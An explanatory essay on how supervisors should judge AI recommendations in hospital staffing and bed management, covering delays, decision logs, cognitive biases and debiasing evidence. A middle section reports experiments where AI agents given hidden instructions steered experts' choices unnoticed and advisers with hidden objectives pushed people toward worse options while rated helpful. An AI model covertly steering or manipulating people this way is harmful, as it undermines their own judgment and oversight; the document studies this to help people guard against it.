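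The time to make that judgement is before the shift, for whole classes of cases and with measured error rates. A supervisor who decides to defer in the middle of a surge may be responding to the queue. For the remaining cases, the evidence supports a routine like this one, although nobody has tested it as a whole:

1. Before you open the recommendation, add your own answer to your reading of the situation, even if it is only "some other bed".
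2. If the two agree, accept, unless both depend on the same doubtful fact or this is a type of case on which the system often fails.
3. If they differ, look for a fact that would settle the matter. The bed manager does not ask whether she or the tool is the better judge of beds. She asks whether the patient in the next bed has influenza, and phones the ward.
4. If you cannot check properly in the time you have, choose the delay or the safe default when it costs less than the risk of accepting.
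5. Override when what you know makes the chance of an error higher than M ÷ (L + M). For the turbine that is one in six, and where the two errors cost the same it is one in two.
6. Record a reason other than the fact that the system recommended it.

The last step follows advice to doctors from the ethicist Daniel Sokol, whom Sánchez cites. In September 2026 Sokol reported that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. A doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding a right one, and a written reason helps in either case. Written reasons also give the organisation the record of disagreements it needs to estimate f.

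If a supervisor is right to defer on a whole class of recommendations, requiring her to approve each one delays the decision and puts her name on it, but does little else. She would do more good by reviewing a sample afterwards and spending the time saved on cases where a check can still change the outcome.

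## Projecting the effects of decisions already taken

A supervisor can judge each recommendation sensibly and still get a bad result, because the screen shows only the effects that have already occurred. Projection, the third level of situation awareness, has to cover both those and the effects still to come.

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the number of patients waiting for a bed. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock, such as patients arriving per hour. A delay is the time between an action and its effect. Feedback occurs when the effect of a decision changes the conditions for later decisions.

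All of these matter if the bed manager asks the ambulance service to take patients elsewhere. Nothing changes at first, because ambulances already on the road keep coming. Even after arrivals slow down, the queue keeps growing as long as more patients arrive than leave. The hospital next door fills up and may start sending patients back. The AI tool predicts demand from past admissions, and its data now show a quiet evening even though just as many people fell ill. Other people's reactions can matter more than the direct effect, as with the Chinese ship, where the most serious risk was China's response to a boarding.

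### Twenty staff short

In an invented example, a large surge ward is 20 staff short at 18:00, and staff arrive three hours after a request. An AI tool compares the number of staff who have checked in with the number the ward needs and recommends requesting the difference. The supervisor reviews its recommendation every hour.

| | Shortage on the screen | Requests if she approves each recommendation | Requests if she subtracts staff on their way |
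|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 19:00 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 20:00 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total requested | | 60 | 20 |
| Surplus at 23:00 | | 40 | 0 |

The tool reports the shortage correctly every time. At 21:00 the first 20 people arrive, the shortage disappears and the tool stops recommending requests. Anyone who judged her decisions at that moment would think they had worked. Another 20 arrive at 22:00, and 20 more at 23:00.

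The rule that avoids this is simple:

request = staff needed − staff present − staff on their way

The rule works as long as nothing else changes before the new staff arrive. Suppose two people also finish their shift every hour and nobody replaces them. By 21:00 six more have left, and the rule leaves the ward six short for the rest of the night, because each request only replaces people who left before she made it. She has to base her requests on the shortage she expects when the new staff arrive. At 18:00 she expects to be 26 short, so she requests 26 people, then two every hour after that.

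### The beer distribution game

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) describes a diner who, still hungry, orders another dinner each time the waiter passes. Nobody does this in a restaurant, but people in Sterman's experiment, published in *Management Science* in 1989, did something similar when the delay was less obvious.

The experiment used the beer distribution game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player ships beer to the customer below and orders more from the supplier above. The beer takes several weeks to arrive. Keeping a case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and owing a case to a customer costs $1 a week. The players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what the public buys. The public buys four cases a week until week 5, then eight a week for the rest of the game.

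Sterman collected 48 games and analysed the 11 with reliable records, which had 44 players, including students and business executives. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same information. Customer demand rose once, by four cases a week, and then stayed level, but the factories' orders climbed from four cases to an average peak of 32. Players ran out of beer, ordered heavily, and then had far too much when the orders arrived.

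To find out why, Sterman fitted a formula to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × beer on order)

Here a is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and b is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. A player with b = 0 forgets an order until it arrives. The average value of b was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of the beer on order.

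A staffing supervisor with b = 0.34 who tried to close the whole remaining gap each hour would request 20 people, then 13, then 9. She would end up with 42 staff for 20 places because she remembered that people were coming but underestimated how much difference they would make.

At one factory, the player completely ignored the beer already on order and asked for about two-thirds of the shortfall every week. The factory's orders reached 50 cases a week, and its stock later reached 69 cases, when the distributor was ordering about five a week. At another factory, the distributor's orders swung even more, but the player counted all the beer on order, and the factory's own orders swung less than the distributor's.

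Afterwards, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew demand rising steeply and then collapsing. They blamed customers for swings that the players' own orders had caused, and some did not believe the true figures when they saw them. A person who makes this mistake will try to predict customers better instead of changing how she orders.

Uncertainty about demand does not fully explain the swings in orders. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all the players how demand would vary, and orders still swung more at each step up the supply chain.

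### When arrivals slow but the queue grows

The beer game is complicated, so its players might have done better on a simpler task. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, removed the delays, the feedback and the other players. They gave 173 MIT graduate students, all of whom had studied calculus, a graph showing how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes.

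Nearly all participants could read the graph, with 96% finding the minute when most people entered and 95% the minute when most left. But only 44% could tell when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. Finding when it was fullest takes no arithmetic. The store fills while more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the two lines cross, at minute 13. The most common wrong answer was minute 8, when the store was filling fastest.

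Cronin and colleagues tried several ways of making the problem easier. Tables and plain text worked no better than graphs, and changing the store to a bathtub did not help. In another experiment, students could leave early if they got everything right, but only about one in seven answered each question about the stock correctly at the first attempt. Some were still wrong after an hour.

In the simplest version, ten people entered an empty store every minute and five left. The 37 students had to write down how many people were inside after each minute. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, but almost half of them got it wrong, mostly by writing 5, 5, 5, 5, 5.

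Cronin and colleagues call the mistake the correlation heuristic, which means assuming that a stock follows the same pattern as its flow. A bed manager who makes this mistake will relax too early. Suppose 11 patients are waiting and seven an hour get a bed. Over the next three hours, 14, 12 and 10 new patients arrive. Arrivals are falling, but the queue grows from 11 to 18, then 23, then 26. It will shrink only when fewer than seven patients arrive in an hour.

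### Simulated towns, cold stores and forest fires

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied how people handle many stocks and delays at once. He observed that most people who write to newspapers about complex political problems think they could do much better if given the chance. He and his colleagues gave people that chance in computer simulations. Participants governed an imaginary developing country called Tanaland in one simulation and served as mayor of the small town of Lohhausen in another.

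In *The Logic of Failure*, Dörner describes how most of the 12 people who governed Tanaland, a simulated region, began well. Their measures improved medical care and the food supply as intended, but the population grew as a result, and after some years there was famine. In Lohhausen, a town that 48 people ran for ten simulated years, results varied a great deal. The better mayors made more decisions and more often asked why things happened.

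These studies are better at suggesting mistakes to look for than at proving how common they are. A reader's commentary, *notes on the logic of failure* (2016), points out that *The Logic of Failure* leaves unclear how the simulations turned actions into results. The designers therefore had a lot of room to decide which behaviour would succeed. They also worked out many of their explanations afterwards.

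*Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022) describes 24 kinds of error from three later simulations. In one simulation, a team looking after cattle herders in the Sahel decided against extending the pasture because there was enough for the herd, without considering that the herd would grow. In a firefighting simulation, people left their trucks where they were because nothing was burning yet, although the trucks were slow and fires spread fast. Dörner and Güss call this status-quo thinking. They did not count how often each error occurred.

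A simpler task gives firmer evidence about delay. Funke reports in *Solving Complex Problems* that Reichert and Dörner had 54 students use a wheel to control the temperature of a cold store after its automatic control had supposedly failed. The temperature responded to the wheel only after a delay. With 100 adjustments each, only a fifth of the students ran the store successfully. Those who did badly tended to react to each reading at once, so they corrected errors they had already corrected. Some who did well could not say what rule they were using. In a simulated ecosystem that Funke built, though, delay did less harm than the number of connections between variables.

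Reports can be delayed as well as effects. In an experiment that Brehmer and Allard published in 1991, people acted as chief of a fire service, sending units to a simulated forest fire that kept spreading while they decided. They did much worse when the units' reports reached them late. They could have let the units, which were at the fire, decide more for themselves, but they made little use of this option. A supervisor whose information is half an hour old might likewise do better to tell the nurse in charge of the ward what she wants to achieve and let the nurse choose the beds.

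### How far this applies to experienced staff

A staffing manager with ten years' experience knows that agency nurses take three hours to arrive, so she seems unlikely to request the same 20 people three times. Sterman accepted a similar point about business, writing that managers do not simply forget the goods they have on order. He thought the trouble in real markets comes mostly from nobody being able to see all the firms' orders together, because each firm knows its own plans but very little about its competitors'.

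Hospitals can have the same problem. If the ward manager and the site manager both see a shortage of 20 staff and each requests 20, the ward gets 40, even though neither has forgotten anything. A supervisor who starts work at 20:00 may not know what her colleague requested at 18:00. If every hospital in the city wants agency staff on the same evening, the delay grows from three hours to five, and a supervisor who expected staff at 21:00 may conclude that her request failed and send another.

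Fu and Gonzalez found that people who played the beer game repeatedly got significantly better at it, contrary to the view that people cannot learn to handle such systems. But a player can see the results of a whole game in an hour or two. A bed manager may have only a handful of serious surges in a year, and may never find out which of her decisions caused the surplus at 23:00.

General experience helps less with the underlying reasoning. The length of people's medical education did not correlate with how well they did on problems like the department store. Experienced staff are therefore probably reliable at judging delays they deal with every week, but more at risk of error when the delay has changed, when other people are acting on the same problem, or when a new AI tool recommends a response to a shortage without showing who is already on the way. Acute stress could make it even harder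 to keep track of pending requests.

### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

Projection can also fail because a correction has an effect that the person making it did not expect. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in this way on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The system followed fixed rules, used no AI and made no recommendations, but the staff faced the same task as someone supervising an AI system that is acting on its own.

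Knight's order router took large orders from customers and split them into smaller ones for the stock exchanges. In late July, technicians installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. One technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code was built to count completed orders and stop sending small ones when the large order was complete. Knight moved the counting part in 2005 and had not tested the old code since. The new code used the same switch that had once turned on the old code.

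When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked properly. The eighth received orders with the switch on, started the old code and kept sending small orders. In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades. The loss was roughly $10 million a minute.

While the orders were going out, the staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had the old code too, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

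They treated the new code as the cause of the fault, when the cause was its absence from one server. The mistake was understandable, because the trouble began on the day the new code went live, and undoing the latest change is often the right response to a new fault. If they had first removed the code from just one of the other servers and watched that server's orders for a minute, they would probably have seen the orders surge. The SEC did not report when they removed the code, so it is unclear how much of the loss this step caused.

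Knight's staff had little to help them. Before the market opened, the firm's systems had sent 97 emails mentioning the old code, but the firm had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display the limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It would probably have been best to disconnect the router before looking for the cause. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

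### Keeping a log of decisions

The staffing supervisor and Knight's technicians would both have needed to know what their earlier actions were about to do. A written log can hold this information when memory does not. For the bed manager's evening it might look like this:

| Time | Decision | Expected effect | Due | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | Request 20 staff | Shortage ends | 21:00 | Fewer than 18 confirmed by 19:00 |
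| 18:20 | Divert ambulances | Arrivals halve, from 14 an hour to 7 | 19:00 | More than 10 arrive between 19:00 and 20:00 |
| 18:30 | Open six overflow beds | Six patients leave the queue | 20:00 | No beds made up by 19:15 |

Before she approves anything else, she checks the list for decisions that have yet to take effect. The list has to include other people's decisions, so everyone who can request staff or move patients should use the same log and hand it over at the end of a shift. The list also helps her notice when decisions affect one another. If six extra beds need two more nurses, the 20 people she requested at 18:00 will no longer be enough.

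The "due" column shows her when to judge a decision. At 19:00 the ward is still 20 short, but she can't tell from that whether the request worked. The last column lists something she can check earlier. If only 12 people have confirmed by 19:00, she can request eight more then instead of waiting for the shortage at 21:00.

Bainbridge noted that people can copy figures into a log without taking them in, and a busy supervisor will resent the typing. Software could fill in the time, the decision and the due time whenever she approves something, but she should write the sign of failure herself, because doing so makes her think about what she expects.

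Where there is time, a supervisor should change one thing and see what happens before changing another. If she diverts ambulances and opens beds at once and the queue shrinks, she won't know which to continue. In a real surge she may have to do both, but she can still separate their effects if she has written down a different sign to expect from each. For example, only diverting ambulances should reduce arrivals.

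Reversible steps are better than irreversible ones when the situation is unclear. Suppose a supervisor isn't sure whether she needs 20 agency workers or ten, and the agency accepts free cancellations until 19:30. She can request 20 at 18:00 and cancel ten later. If she waits until 19:30 to be certain, nobody arrives before 22:30. But a step is reversible only if she can also undo its effects. Knight Capital, for example, couldn't take back its trades even though it could reinstall its code in minutes.

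### A two-minute premortem

A premortem, popularised by Gary Klein, is a way to look for problems before a decision takes effect. People imagine that the plan has already failed, and each writes down why before anyone speaks. The crystal-ball exercise for naval officers is similar, but the officers use it to question their assessment of the present rather than a plan.

The short version suits a supervisor with a colleague nearby. She says, "It's 23:00 and requesting these staff turned out to be a mistake. What happened?" Her colleague might answer that the site manager had requested them too, or that the staff arrived and nobody had the passwords to give them access to the records system. She can check the first with a phone call and fix the second before the staff arrive. At Knight, someone asked to imagine beforehand that removing the new code had made things worse, and to explain why,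 might have asked what the servers would run without it.

The evidence for the premortem is weaker than its reputation. In his 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 study in which Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events. People gave more reasons when they took the event as certain, but placing it in the past made no difference. The study did not test whether the reasons were correct.

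In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 people assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the experiment did not establish that people made better decisions. Spending two minutes on a premortem is reasonable for a decision that would be hard to undo, but too long for every transfer.

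### What forecasts and simulations add

Software is good at the parts of projection that people do badly. It can keep a running total without confusing a flow with a stock, and it can keep track of requests already made. It is also more consistent than people. When Sterman replaced the beer-game players with formulas fitted to their own behaviour, costs fell by about 5%. A simulation can let the bed manager compare plans before she commits to one, such as requesting 20 staff now, or 10 now and 10 at 19:00.

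But Sterman concluded that even with a perfect forecast, a manager who ignores existing orders would still order too much. An AI tool can have the same fault. The one on the surge ward counted the people who had checked in but not those who were still coming, so at 19:00 it recommended another 20. A supervisor might take this as new evidence that she needed more people, when the tool had only failed to account for her first decision.

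She can test in a few seconds whether the tool counts the people she has already requested. After approving the request at 18:00, she looks at the forecast for 21:00. If it still predicts a shortage of 20, the tool has not counted them, and she has to subtract them herself. If the predicted shortage falls to zero, the tool has counted them, and she must not subtract them again. For example, if the tool has counted the 20 people on their way and still predicts a shortage of five, subtracting the 20 again would lead her to request nobody and leave the ward five short.

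A tool that includes her request may still overestimate how many staff will arrive. If one in ten agency staff usually fails to turn up, 20 requests bring about 18 people. A single-number forecast doesn't show this, so she needs to know how the tool accounts for cancellations and late arrivals.

Past decisions can also make a tool's predictions misleading by shaping the data it learns from. In the 1990s researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that doctors had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment kept many of them alive. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had made their risk appear low.

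Successful action can also make a good forecast look bad. Suppose the tool predicts a shortage of 20 people at 21:00, the supervisor requests 20, and the shortage never happens. Comparing the forecast with the outcome would then show a false alarm. If the organisation calculates the tool's error rate this way, supervisors will learn to distrust the tool. If the organisation retrains the tool on the same records, the tool may learn to predict no shortage on similar evenings. To prevent both, the organisation has to keep the decision log alongside the outcomes and score each forecast against what would probably have happened without the request.

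## Recognising one's own biases while deciding

A decision log records what the bed manager approved and what she expected to happen, but not whether she approved a transfer because the bed suited the patient or because ambulances were queuing. If a colleague asked, she would remember wanting to put every patient in the right bed and say that she had judged each case on its merits. That would accurately describe her intentions, but intentions are poor evidence of what influenced her decisions.

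### The bias blind spot

In surveys reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross found that people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves as better than average read how a bias could have distorted those ratings, but still insisted the ratings were accurate. In another, participants saw a peer's explanations of a test result as self-serving but found no bias in their own similar explanations.

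The web page *Bias blind spot* explains how researchers score a later questionnaire. A person rates herself and the average American on 14 biases, from 1 to 7. Researchers subtract her own rating from the average American's on each bias, then average the differences. If she gives herself 3 and the average American 5 on every item, she scores 2. She may be right, since some people are less biased than average, but if nearly everyone in a representative group scores above zero, many of them must be wrong.

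In *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin (2007) explains that people rely heavily on introspection to judge their own bias, although bias tends to work without their awareness. This seems to be the main reason they miss it. A supervisor who finds no wish in herself to favour the machine concludes that she has not favoured it. People are also convinced that they see things as they are, so they assume that anyone who sees them differently is biased. On a busy ward, this could lead a supervisor to decide that a colleague who questions a transfer is the one with faulty judgement.

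Pronin and Matthew Kugler found in 2007 that people stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers after learning how much of judgement is unconscious. This is encouraging, but people find it harder to keep bias out of their decisions than to admit they have it.

Clever people are no better at noticing their own biases. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a larger blind spot. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. West and colleagues also wrote that clever people are less prone to most biases. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points this out in response to a magazine article that took the study to mean that clever people are more biased.

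### Estate agents and the listed price

Anchoring is the pull that the first number or opinion a person meets has on her later judgement. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, inspect a house and value it. All the agents received the same information except for the listed price, which the researchers varied. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. Dividing the difference in valuations by the difference in listed prices gives the strength of the anchor:

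(75,190 − 67,811) ÷ (83,900 − 65,900) = 0.41

Each extra $1,000 in a house's listed price added about $410 to an agent's valuation and about $480 to the valuation of a student with no experience of selling houses. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, notes that the agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience. The students admitted that the listed price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and the neighbourhood.

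It was reasonable for the listed price to have some influence, because it normally comes from somebody who knows the market. The experiment can't show how much influence would have been right. But an agent who believes the price had no effect on him has no reason to allow for it.

### The Anthropic trial

An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, can provide an anchor at each step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a randomised trial of this on 27 October 2026. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) introduces the trial, and *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports it in full.

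Fifty professional analysts trained in estimating cause and effect from data spent about an hour working on a fictional case with Claude Code, a coding agent. A farming cooperative had subsidised an advisory service, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3–4% to be worth extending, but the board had not said how to measure productivity.

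Each analyst had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options. A separate coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that side.

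新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report with a sensational tone but detailed figures, gives the results for each decision:

| Decision | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | All equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
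| How to compare them | Changes over time, or levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled in the service, or all members | 81% |

On average, analysts' choices matched the agent's 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and 14% chose it when the agent favoured the other one, the difference would be 72 percentage points, which is what Herdagdelen and colleagues found (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). So the coin flip determined roughly 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would probably have made the same choice either way, and about half of those choices matched the agent's by chance.

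In 38 cases, an analyst expressed a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts changed their preference 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. 新智元 describes an analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent proposed changing two of the four decisions, and the analyst accepted in one short line.

#### What the analysts said afterwards

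The analysts then explained their choices without being able to reread the conversation. They remembered most of their decisions correctly. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident as the rest (71 out of 100, compared with 73).

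The questionnaire asked the analysts why they had chosen one option over the other, and they could answer that properly by giving the argument without saying who made it first. The 15% figure therefore doesn't show that analysts who left out the agent had forgotten its part or were hiding it. But a manager reading those answers would have had little sign that the agent had shaped the decisions.

#### The final recommendation

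The agent also favoured one side in the final recommendation, again chosen by coin flip. Its direct effect was smaller here, making analysts 17 percentage points more likely to recommend the side it favoured (p = 0.069). If the agent had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, so the result falls short of the usual 5% standard. The side it favoured also made analysts 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this too could be chance (p = 0.110).

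The indirect effect may have been larger. Each of the four earlier decisions could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. A supervisor who thinks hard only about the final approval may therefore be too late, because earlier choices about what to count have already made one answer look obvious.

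#### Limits of the trial

Both options were defensible each time, so the analysts were not wrong to follow the agent, and the trial does not measure overreliance. Someone with no strong view can sensibly save time by accepting a well-argued suggestion.

The agent also had instructions to take a side, unlike most agents. The trial used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. A bed manager who knows her wards might resist the agent more often. According to KIberblick, almost a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience in analysis, and the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

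Even an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so ordinary agents have leanings too. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, relays the researchers' warning that many teams using the same model could reach a false consensus. If five hospitals used tools that all favoured the same way of counting beds, their agreement would amount to only one source of evidence.

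Giving up the AI agent would not make analysts neutral. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a reanalysis of a project in which many teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The researchers' prior beliefs were a major reason their results differed. AI agents given an anti-immigration opinion in their instructions showed no detectable shift in their results.

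Working without the agent also had practical disadvantages. Eleven other analysts chose to do the task without AI. Six of them made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes for the group without AI and 65 for the group with it. The difference in error rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but because the 11 chose to work without AI, they may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their work.

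#### Whether expertise helps

IT之家 reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably weaken the agent's influence. The trial had only 50 people, however, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. In a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with an agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to finish less so that they could break the task down and examine the agent's output.

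The two results may fit together. Expertise helps a person notice that something is wrong, and in Anthropic's trial neither option was wrong.

An AI adviser can steer people towards a worse choice even when they find it helpful. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions. Two of the three advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and they shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions. In those decisions, 87% and 79% of participants still called the two advisers helpful.

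### Outward signs of bias

A supervisor can't reliably notice her own biases while deciding, but she can check what she has done for signs of them. The five biases that matter most for her each tend to show in the log or in behaviour that a colleague could see.

The Anthropic trial relates most directly to anchoring and automation bias. Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking evidence for what one already believes and giving that evidence too much weight.

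Escalating commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, 240 business students divided $20 million of research money between two divisions of a company. Students who had earlier chosen to fund a division and then learned that it had done badly gave it about $13 million. When someone else had made the earlier choice, students gave the failing division roughly $9 million.

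Action bias is a preference for doing something when waiting would be better. Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues studied 286 penalty kicks in football and found that goalkeepers dived to one side about 94% of the time, although 29% of kicks went to the centre. Goalkeepers saved a third of shots when they stayed in the centre and about one in seven or eight when they dived. The comparison is weak, since goalkeepers stayed put for only 18 kicks and kickers would adapt if goalkeepers did so more often. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggested that a goalkeeper feels worse about letting in a goal after standing still than after diving. A bed manager who waits for a diversion to take effect faces the same pressure to act, because others can see that she is doing nothing.

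| Bias | Sign to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Her figure is close to the first one she saw, and she wrote down none of her own beforehand | The first figure was right |
| Confirmation | None of her last three checks could have counted against her account | A colleague has already made those checks |
| Escalating commitment | Her own limit for stopping has passed, and she has carried on or moved the limit | New facts justify a new limit |
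| Action bias | She takes a second step before the first is due to work, with no new information | Waiting would be dangerous |
| Automation bias | She approves faster than she could read the recommendation, or her reason repeats its wording | The case is routine |

The bed manager has written in her log that diverting ambulances is failing if more than ten arrive between 19:00 and 20:00. Twelve arrive, but at 20:00 she extends the diversion, explaining that she has already asked the other hospitals to help. Her colleague can point out, without guessing what she is thinking, that the limit has been passed and that her reason concerns what she has already done rather than what the diversion will do next.

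When a supervisor notices a sign of bias in one of her decisions, quickly checking one fact is a better response than reversing the decision. Suppose that bias distorts ten of her next 100 decisions, and that a sign appears in 80% of those and in 20% of the sound ones. She will see signs in eight distorted decisions and 18 sound ones, so fewer than a third of the decisions with a sign will be distorted. Reversing all 26 would do more harm than good unless leaving a distorted decision in place did much more harm than reversing a sound one.

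Supervisors can also rely on AI too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. Repeatedly overriding the tool without naming a fact it lacked would be a sign of overconfidence, and supervisors who have just read about automation bias may be especially likely to do this.

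### Remedies and their trials

#### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be objective does little to reduce bias, but having them ask a specific question can help. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies that pointed in different directions. Participants told to be as objective as a judge still favoured the study that agreed with them. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have rated the same study as highly if its results had come out the other way, and this largely removed the bias.

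Considering reasons why an initial figure might be wrong also reduces its influence on experts. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked 60 German car mechanics and dealers to value a used car after mentioning either a high or a low price. The two groups' valuations differed by about 1,000 marks. When the researchers also asked for arguments against the price they had mentioned, the difference was about 350 marks.

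A supervisor should ask for one or two reasons, not a long list. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found in 2002 that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable. They apparently took the difficulty of finding ten as evidence that there were few. The bed manager could ask, "What would make this the wrong bed?" and stop after two answers. None of these experiments put people under stress.

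#### Written judgements and prediction records

Deciding before seeing the advice had mixed results in the face-matching experiments, and a prior view gave only partial protection in the Anthropic trial. Of the people who spoke first, 60% switched sides, which is lower than the 86% rate at which analysts followed the agent overall, but those people may have felt most strongly. A written first answer is still useful because it makes a change of mind visible. If the bed manager writes "bed 9" and then approves bed 14, she can add the fact that changed her mind, and if she can't think of one, the change is worth checking.

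A prediction record tests her confidence over many decisions. Suppose she writes "90% sure" beside 20 predictions and 14 come true. She has been right 70% of the time, so she is overconfident by 20 points. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting, turns this into a single number by averaging the squared gap between each forecast and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

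(14 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9²) ÷ 20 = 0.25

Lower scores are better, and she would get 0.25 by writing "50%" every time. With the same knowledge and a more modest "70%", she would have scored 0.21.

Weather forecasters, who make predictions daily and soon learn the results, are often well calibrated. This suggests that recording predictions and their results helps, although forecasters differ from bed managers in many other ways. A bed manager could take years to collect twenty predictions about city-wide surges, so she would do better to start with everyday events, such as whether a patient will leave by 19:00. She can write down predictions during a surge, but she has to learn from them afterwards.

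#### Training in one session

A single training session can reduce biases for months. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who played a computer game about several biases, with practice and personal feedback, showed at least 32% less bias immediately afterwards and at least 24% less two or three months later. A training video reduced bias by about 19% both times. The researchers measured bias with questionnaires on the biases the training had covered, and did not test people during an emergency.

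In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested the training in a setting closer to real work. Graduate students in professional programmes played the game either before or after an unannounced business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Those who played it first were less likely to choose the inferior option that fit their first hypothesis. Nothing in the case reminded them of the training, so this is the best evidence that it transfers. However, the course timetable determined who trained first, and the case was still a classroom exercise.

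Other training has failed. Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students on an emergency-medicine placement to recognise two biases and counter them with a deliberate strategy, and reported in 2014 that the students made no fewer diagnostic errors than a comparison group. The game may have worked better because it gave people feedback on their own mistakes, but the tasks and biases also differed. Training also seems to help least the people who need it most, since Scopelliti and colleagues found in 2015 that people with a larger blind spot improved less after it.

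Feedback on a person's own errors matters for AI supervision too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with deliberately wrong marks, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Megalokonomou said in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and trainers need to show them how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. The team is developing a programme for teachers on that basis.

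#### Checklists

Of these remedies, checklists have the best evidence from conditions resembling an emergency. In a trial Alexander Arriaga and colleagues published in 2013, 17 operating-theatre teams handled 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest during surgery. They missed 6% of the life-saving steps with a checklist and 23% without one.

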